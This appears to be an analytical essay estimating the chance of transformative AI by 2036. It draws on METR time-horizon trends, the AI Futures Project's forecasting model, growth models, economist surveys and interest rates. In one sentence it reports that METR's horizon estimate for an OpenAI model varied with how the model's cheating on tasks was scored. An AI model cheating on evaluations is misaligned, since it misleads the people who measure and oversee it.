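An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 6 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately. But a 17-hour horizon clearly means much less for work where failure has serious consequences.

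Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects METR's figures for recent models, including these:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

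METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. If this one is too, the 80% horizon is probably between four and ten hours, since it has recently been four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. In January, Cotra had forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A month later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

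The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR considered measurements above that length unreliable until it added longer tasks. METR (2026) also estimated one OpenAI model's horizon at anywhere from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

The human times are uncertain too, because METR averages only the successful attempts and sometimes relies on an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but hardly changed the doubling time. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in only about five months.

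Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem. For an AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rises steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2024, when the trend seemed to speed up. This can't fully explain the apparent speed-up, because horizons have kept growing at least as fast since then.

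### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model meant to link time horizons to the arrival of transformative AI, which time horizons alone can't date. The model projects the growth of effective compute until there is enough for an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. AI then gradually takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and progress accelerates towards top-expert AI. Each author enters a range of values for every input, and the model runs many simulations.

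The first version used time horizons to set the requirement for AC. Kokotajlo's median guess was that AC needed an 80% horizon of three years. He cut this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If a year is 2,000 working hours, Mythos Preview was 9.3 doublings short of the one-year requirement. At 129 days per doubling, closing that gap would take until mid-2029. The three-year requirement would add only seven months.

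The authors also lowered their estimates of the doubling time that spring, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for his colleague Eli Lifland. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports how far their median dates for AC moved in three months:

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

By August the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways of estimating what AC requires. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The project extends this relationship and guesses what the company's revenue would be when AC arrives.

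The other, which they prefer, uses the coding speedup, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A speedup of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track the speedup minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. If the speedup is now S, doubles (in this sense) every d months, and must reach A for AC, then:

months until AC = d × log₂((A − 1)/(S − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current speedup of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speedup of 20x. The speedup minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC would arrive in about May 2028. The following table shows how the date changes with different inputs.

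| Speedup in August 2026 | Doubling time | Speedup needed for AC | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | Mid-2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | Late 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | Mid-2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 12 months | 20x | Late 2030 |
| 1.04x | 14 months | 20x | End of 2036 |

The 4x speedup comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's own staff. The 1.04x is the bottom of a range from METR's study of programmers, and Kokotajlo treats it as close to a lower bound. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Going from 1.04x to AC would still take under four years at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

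All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates for AC, though less "independently" than Kokotajlo suggested. The same people chose the inputs for each, and each uses the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would move all three dates together. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple speedup calculation before he settled on his inputs for it.

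The range around the medians is also wide. With inputs from Brendan Halstead, a third author, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, leaving a 20% chance that even coding will not be fully automated by January 2035.

### Top-expert AI by 2036

AC is a much easier milestone than transformative AI. Top-expert AI is closer to transformative AI, and the published figures imply a minimum chance that top-expert AI arrives by the end of 2036.

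| Author | Evidence from before November 2026 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Median no later than early 2029 | Over 50% |
| Lifland | Median of January 2035, his latest since the start of 2025 | Over 50% |
| Halstead | His probabilities for AC and his limits on the delay after it | At least 35% |

Halstead's simulations imply at least a 35% chance of top-expert AI by the mid-2030s. He thought the model allowed too many long delays between AC and top-expert AI, so he capped the delay at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. AC arrives by January 2030 in 60% of his simulations, and half of those have a cap of two or five years, so at least 30% reach top-expert AI within five years of that date. AC arrives in the following five years in another 20%, and a quarter of those have the two-year cap, which adds 5%. His actual estimate must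 be higher, because many simulations reach top-expert AI well before the cap.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their forecasts sharply towards earlier dates. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028. The probability by 2036 must be at least as high, since it includes the years before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had in 2024 and most of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself had probably caused most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that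 large by November.

The authors responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. Relying on the matching simulations is risky because they were a small, unusual part of the total. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is an error in the model, which the authors were still looking for when they published.

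The evidence from Anthropic is also hard for outsiders to assess, and it covers only one company over one year. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster could reasonably give the Anthropic evidence less weight than the authors did, and would then return to roughly their August figures, which were already far above ten percent.

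### As fast as technically feasible

Since August 2026 these forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. Before that, the documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the authors explicitly assumed there would be none.

Karnofsky's claim has no such condition, so we have to allow for a slowdown before comparing the two. If P is the chance of top-expert AI by 2036 at full speed, and s is the chance of a slowdown that delays it past 2036, the unconditional chance is P × (1 − s). If P is 80% and s is 30%, the unconditional chance is 56%. For it to fall below ten percent with the same P, s would have to be above 87.5%. If P is 35%, Halstead's minimum, s would have to be above about 71%.

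If top-expert AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a brief pause wouldn't be enough. The slowdown would have to delay it by more than six years in every company and country that could build it. The authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took their advice, the unconditional probability could be much lower than the published forecasts without contradicting them.

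### Curves that bend upwards

Critics of the group's earlier forecasts, made for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, objected most to curves that rise faster than an exponential. Suppose the horizon first doubles in 129 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 129 / 0.1 = 1,290 days, so the horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years. If each doubling took only 5% less time, this would take about seven years. The forecast date therefore depends largely on a small assumed speed-up that nobody can measure precisely.

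So far the plain exponential has fit the data better. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that it fits the results up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the faster line in *AI 2027* would reach four hours by the end of that year. By the end of 2025, the best model in METR's data had reached 66 minutes, and Mythos Preview was still below four hours the following April.

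The authors have partly conceded the point. They say people disagree strongly about how far the horizon trend will bend upwards, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. This was one of their reasons for moving to the coding speedup, where the assumption matters less. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also argues that nobody can avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it. This is true, and it is a reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't make this particular forecast more accurate.

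Lifland has been willing to revise his forecast in both directions. His median for top-expert AI was 2031 in April 2025, then 2033 after he and his colleagues corrected errors in their model, then 2035. He has since moved it several years earlier. Such large changes within two years suggest that any single date deserves little trust, but all of his medians imply at least a 50% chance by 2036.

The group also checks its scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. The speedup of AI research, which matters most to their forecast, was only 17% of what they had predicted. After METR's assessment, they put the speedup five months ahead of the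 scenario. Some of that change must be real, but its size also suggests that estimates of the speedup are very uncertain.

### Self-reported speedups

Many of those estimates come from asking employees how much faster AI makes them. According to Anthropic's surveys, the coding speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the speedup minus 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure is the median among thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Part of the rise could come from comparing different groups and different kinds of average.

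Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that the growth rate would still be right unless the exaggeration has been growing. If people always report twice the true gain, the reported gain doubles as often as the true one. He also used a doubling time of five months, well above the two months in the raw surveys, partly in deference to researchers who thought the growth was slower.

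Exaggeration might well grow, since enthusiasm for a tool tends to rise as colleagues adopt it. But the table of arrival dates shows that this alone could do little to push the forecast for AC past 2036. For AC to arrive after 2036, the doubling time would have to be more than about 14 months if the true speedup last August was only 1.04x, or more than about 29 months if it was 2x.

### From checkable tasks to real work

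The hardest question is whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to the rest of scientific and technical work. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the answers. Its human testers know as little about the project as a new employee would, so they take longer than an experienced employee. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

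AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. A choice of research direction is harder to check, because it may take months to find out whether it was good. METR's November update included some hard-to-check tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

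Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the trend implies time horizons 33 times longer than the one OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. If the internal horizons also double every 129 days, even a 41-fold gap amounts to a delay of less than two years. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the trend will be a poor guide to useful work. Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, so the slowdown is a reason to be cautious about the trend but doesn't refute it.

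There is evidence on the other side. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends, though at very different levels, in other activities, including self-driving and computer use. Halstead cites early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, although again on tasks with checkable answers. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up real research, which requires judgement.

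Davidson, who built the semi-informative prior, thinks METR's assessment rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speedup. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), he calls the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because computing power could still become the limit later.

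### Settings that give less than ten percent

We can test how pessimistic the inputs have to be by combining a slower trend with a gap between coding and other work. The table starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon and shows when AI would reach a horizon of one working year. The last two columns cover work in which AI's horizon is a hundred or a thousand times shorter than in coding.

| Doubling time | Coding | 100 times shorter | 1,000 times shorter |
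|---|---|---|---|
| 129 days, as since 2023 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 7 months, as from 2019 to early 2025 | 2031 | 2035 | 2037 |
| 12 months | 2035 | 2042 | 2045 |

A return to slower growth is quite possible. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted one in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning and can't do so forever. METR's November figures showed no sign of a slowdown.

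Even the later dates in the table imply a probability of at least ten percent. A forecaster who thinks 2037 is the most likely date should give nearly even odds of an earlier one. Someone with a median of 2045, who thinks the remaining time could easily be half or twice as long, should put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at almost 20 percent. A forecast below ten percent would require unusual confidence in the slow trend, or the belief that a horizon of one working year is far too low a requirement.

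Raising the required time horizon has less effect than one might expect, because at seven months per doubling the coding horizon would reach about 500 working years by the end of 2036. If no finite horizon is enough for AC, an exponential trend never reaches it, but this wouldn't affect the forecasts based on speedup and revenue, which don't depend on time horizons.

The realistic way to get a low figure is to combine several doubts from outside the model. Suppose someone gives top-expert AI an 80% chance by 2036 if nothing slows progress and skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement. If they put even odds on each of those conditions, the chance falls to 20%. If they also put even odds on top-expert AI automating most of science and technology before the deadline, the chance of transformative AI is exactly ten percent. Each doubt is reasonable, but METR's evidence from Anthropic,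 if it holds up, makes it harder to defend only even odds that skill carries over to judgement.

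## Growth models and economists' forecasts

AI could automate most research by 2036 and still have changed little outside the laboratory. Economists disagree widely about how quickly better technology makes the economy bigger. In some growth models, AI makes the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. Other economists expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth, but that forecast is not evidence that transformative AI is far away.

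### How growth can feed on itself

A bigger economy can support more researchers, and their ideas make the economy bigger still. The simplest way to write this feedback is:

growth rate of output = c × Y^B

Here Y is total output, c is a constant, and B measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. If B is zero, the economy grows at the same percentage rate forever. If B is above zero, that rate rises as the economy gets larger.

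Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* why B might be above zero. If we double the number of factories and workers, output doubles, because the new factories can use the existing ideas. If we also double the level of technology, output more than doubles.

For most of history, extra output fed more people, who then had more ideas. From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer led to more people. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% or so a year since about 1900. AI that could replace human workers would restart this feedback, because extra output could then buy more workers and researchers.

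Some evidence supports this account of the past. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BC matched their ranking by technology in 1500. But five regions are a small sample, and most research on very long-run growth emphasises a one-off change around the industrial revolution rather than a gradual acceleration.

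### Extrapolating twelve thousand years of growth

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) fits an equation of this kind, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite, and concludes instead that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) again gives a median of 2047.

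According to Davidson, Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. That means a 10% chance by 2034, and drawing a straight line from there to the median gives about 19% by 2036. The model's actual figure for 2036 is probably a little lower, because the chance rises more slowly at the early end. Karnofsky's 2021 table gave the range as 2043 to 2065, which leaves out the earlier half of the forecast.

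So an extrapolation that uses no information about AI gives more than ten percent, even for the most demanding milestone. But it isn't a good reason to believe the figure, because the model already fits the present badly. Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been slower than expected from earlier history. His projected figures imply that B is about 0.56 and that the world economy should now be growing by 8 or 9% a year, but it is growing by about 3%.

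If we start the same equation from 3% growth, growth doesn't reach 30% until around 2080. Davidson made a similar correction and found that it delayed explosive growth by about forty years. With B at 0.56, output would have to become about sixty times larger before growth was ten times faster, and that can't happen by 2036. Explosive growth by then would require AI to strengthen the feedback from output to growth, and we can't infer from ancient output figures whether it will.

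In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. The curve had fitted the past well, but the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

### Davidson's estimate for this century

Davidson concluded that economics gives no strong reason to rule out explosive growth by 2100, and he gave such growth a chance of more than 10% this century. He put the chance of developing, in time, AI that could replace human workers at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth at more than a third. Elsewhere in his report, he put the overall chance of explosive growth at about 30%.

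He gives no figure for 2036, but a rough one is a third of his 8% central estimate for AGI by that year, or just under 3%, even ignoring the delay between AGI and faster growth. With the same one-in-three chance, the probability of explosive growth by 2036 reaches ten percent only if AI that can replace workers has a 30% chance of arriving early enough to leave time to build what a much larger economy needs.

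Davidson himself doubted that explosive growth would come in the next twenty years. If growth were about to reach 30% a year, we should first see faster growth in a sector large enough to pull up the rest of the economy. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for early signs of an acceleration, using American data on productivity, wages and investment. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested it would arrive around 2100.

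But Nordhaus's data end in 2014, long before the current AI boom. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. That is the kind of early sign Davidson was looking for, though it is only about a thousandth of world output.

Davidson also examined a survey of growth experts, all of whom thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. An expert could give that answer and still believe in a 9% chance of explosive growth, because the survey didn't ask about less likely outcomes. Davidson thought this unlikely, since the answers fitted bell curves that imply far less than a 1% chance of explosive growth. The survey also showed the experts growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention AI.

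### Adding up the tasks that AI can do

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. His method multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

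About 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, were exposed to AI. Acemoglu assumed companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade.

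Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collect this and several other estimates:

| Estimate | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Makes GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 |
| OECD (2025) | Adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in output per worker, in countries highly exposed to AI |
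| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Adds 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth |

The Wharton estimate for 2035 is smaller than the American economy's normal growth in a single year. The low end of Aghion and Bunel's range is seven times Acemoglu's figure, so even economists who base their estimates on counts of tasks disagree widely about how many companies will automate and how much they will save.

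All four estimates are based on roughly the abilities of the AI systems available at the time, with some allowance for better software around them. Aghion and Bunel, for example, used a list of tasks that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could do with suitable tools. None of the four includes a probability that AI will learn to do the remaining tasks. Someone could accept Acemoglu's arithmetic and still give transformative AI an even chance by 2036, because he was calculating the value of a much weaker technology.

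The formula also leaves out the feedback from research. If every task were exposed and worth automating, with the same 15% saving, productivity would rise by 15% in ten years, or about 1.4% a year, which is a large gain but far short of explosive growth. Aghion and Bunel note that such gains are probably temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

Economists get very different results when they do assume AGI. In a model by Anton Korinek, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year, although workers' wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. The gap between 18% and 0.07% comes mainly from what the two economists assume AI can do.

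### What economists expect

In the Chicago Fed study, Karger and colleagues asked separately about AI's abilities and its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Participants estimated which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030:

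- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and completes years of research in months or even days.

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%, which makes at least moderate progress 61.4% likely. Yet their median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with 2.4% at the time of the survey.

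| Group | Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The last column is surprising. The economists assumed that AI had been better than people at most tasks for at least fifteen years, and they still expected growth of only 3.5%, which is slower than the American economy grew between 1951 and 1973.

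Their most common reason was slow adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even after rapid progress, they expected workers to use generative AI for only 62% of working hours in 2050.

Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. Some participants also assumed slower progress in robotics than the rapid scenario describes, so their growth forecasts may be for less capable AI. The funder's opinions probably don't explain the low figures, though, because Open Philanthropy paid for the study.

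### The chance of very fast growth

Karger and colleagues asked each participant for three growth forecasts rather than the probability of explosive growth: a middle forecast, a low one with a 10% chance of growth falling below it, and a high one with a 10% chance of growth exceeding it. They then fitted a bell curve to each person's answers and combined the curves.

The economists' combined curve puts the chance of growth above 10% a year at 0.0%, after rounding, in 2025–2029 and 0.9% in 2045–2049. A straight line between the two periods gives about 0.4% for the mid-2030s. As a check, the chance of such growth in the rapid scenario is 1.5% in the first period and 5.0% in the second. Multiplying those by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives 0.2% and 0.7%, which again implies about 0.4% for the mid-2030s. Explosive growth is three times as fast and would have to be worldwide, so its probability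 must be lower still.

The exact figure is not very reliable because it depends on the shape of the fitted curves. A bell curve gives almost no probability to extreme outcomes, and an economist who believed there was a 5% chance of explosive growth had no way to report it. But even without the curves, the economists' forecasts put transformative AI by the mid-2030s below ten percent. The median economist's high forecast for 2045–2049 was 5% growth, which implies at most about a 10% chance of faster growth even a decade after the mid-2030s.

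### Bottlenecks, adoption and automated research

Economists who expect explosive growth and those who don't often use similar models. They disagree about whether AI can replace people in nearly every task and about how quickly the rest of the economy can keep up.

A few tasks that AI can't do could limit economic growth. Suppose 10% of all work still needs people, and no amount of other work can make up for it. If AI does the other 90% almost for free and everyone moves into the remaining jobs, output can rise at most tenfold. If 30% of work still needs people, output can only a little more than triple.

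Such a bottleneck limits how large the economy can get, but growth can be very fast until it reaches that limit. A tenfold rise spread over ten years is 26% a year. Growth of 30% a year for a decade would raise output almost fourteenfold, which is possible only if people are essential for no more than about 7% of the work. Davidson similarly says that partial automation could cause a large but temporary boost.

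He also considers limits that automation might not remove. Regulators may restrict AI, mines and power stations take time to build, and some experiments can't be hurried. But he argues that companies and governments would have huge incentives to remove these obstacles, and that one country could be enough to start the process. Large economies have already grown by 10% a year while catching up with richer ones, and people manage businesses that grow by 30% a year. He puts the chance that such a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth below 50%, but admits that he spent very little time on the question.

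Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach similar odds, giving explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The economists in the survey gave much lower odds, with only a 5% chance of growth above 10% in the late 2040s even after rapid progress.

Another objection is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Over the past century, the number of researchers has had to keep growing to keep technology improving at a steady rate. Davidson's models already include this effect. If AI can do research, the number of researchers can grow as fast as companies can build computers, and in many of the models that growth outweighs the increasing difficulty.

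The comparison with electricity is strongest for factories, hospitals and government offices, which have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. It is weaker for AI research, because the companies that build AI are also the first to use it there. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up that work, while most firms elsewhere report no effect on productivity. Capable AI could also help organisations reorganise, which electric motors could not, but that wouldn't remove construction delays.

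Better information about AI might not settle economists' disagreement about growth. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement over growth within a given AI scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, while disagreement over which scenario was coming accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because two people who chose the same broad scenario could still have imagined different AI.

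In February 2026, economists on another panel gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the figure in the main survey, but the two groups' growth forecasts for 2030 were about the same. A forecast of ordinary growth is therefore very weak evidence about whether an economist expects advanced AI.

### Where economists fall below ten percent

Economists' forecasts clearly put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 below ten percent if the term means AI that makes the economy grow much faster. According to Davidson, Cotra used a definition of this kind in her 2020 draft: AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year.

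Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution is less strict about timing. By Davidson's figures, world output was growing by about 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% in 1900. A jump from today's growth to 30% would be the same tenfold increase, but the earlier one took centuries, so ten years of GDP figures would have been a poor way to tell whether the industrial revolution had begun.

The survey's rapid scenario is the closest match to the automation of scientific work, which Karnofsky mainly had in mind. The economists gave this scenario an average chance of 14% by the end of 2030, which implies about 28% by the end of 2036 if the annual hazard stays constant. Their median answer of 10% implies about 21%. Both figures may be a little high, because participants chose the closest of three descriptions, and AI could fall well short of the rapid scenario and still be closer to it than to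 the moderate one. They could also be too low, because the scenario requires robots that can work in any home and AI that can write prize-winning novels, and science could be automated without either.

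## Interest rates, bond yields and AI investment

Long-term interest rates may be a better guide than surveys of economists to what well-informed people expect, because people who lend money for thirty years can lose a great deal if their forecasts are wrong, while economists who answer surveys lose nothing. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that these rates were much too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. They then expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

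### Why the prospect of AI should raise interest rates

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and neither do people who expect everyone to be dead by then. If enough people expect either outcome, fewer will lend, and borrowers will have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation).

Suppose there is an even chance that humanity will die out next year. Someone who lends $10 has only a 50% chance of being alive to get it back, so to break even they need a repayment of $20, which is an interest rate of 100%.

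A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, covers both cases:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ measures how much people prefer having money now to later, partly because they might die first. σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The real rates that Chow and colleagues examined had never gone above 5%.

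They prefer interest rates to share prices because the prospect of either extinction or rapid growth would push interest rates up. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth could raise or lower their value, since higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

To test the link between real interest rates and growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. But these bonds go back only a few decades and the periods overlap, so there are few independent observations. They also found a similar link using survey forecasts from 89 countries. Most of these economies grew by a few percent a year, so we can't be sure the link would hold at 30% growth.

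The evidence on extinction comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

The paper defines transformative AI as technology that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or kills everyone. This is a much more demanding standard than automating science. But a 30-year bond bought today runs until 2056, so its price should also reflect AI that automates science by 2036 and sets off explosive growth a decade later.

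### What a ten percent chance would add

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows what growth will be. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a model in which the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. With yearly probabilities based on Cotra's 2022 forecast, which gave a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the 30-year real interest rate is about three percentage points higher than it would be without AI. A 20% chance by 2043 adds 1.1 points, and a 10% chance adds 0.5.

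The effect on interest rates is about the same size as the annual hazard. If there is a 1% chance each year that money will stop mattering, because everyone is either dead or very rich, lenders will want about one percentage point more interest. A 10% chance by 2036 now requires a hazard of about 1% a year, so it should add about one point at most. This table gives rough calculations under the same assumptions, starting from December 2026 with a constant hazard.

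| Chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 | Added to the 10-year real rate | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 points | 0.45 points |
| 10% | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 15% | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |

To tell a 5% chance of transformative AI from a 15% chance, we would have to detect a difference of about one percentage point in the 30-year rate, which often moves more than that for other reasons. According to FRED's monthly series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, it rose from 0.33% in December 2012 to 1.61% a year later, and from -0.42% in December 2021 to 1.40% in December 2022. Chow and colleagues attribute the 2022 rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the 10-year rate rose from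 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days last month. That increase is most of what a 5% chance of transformative AI would add.

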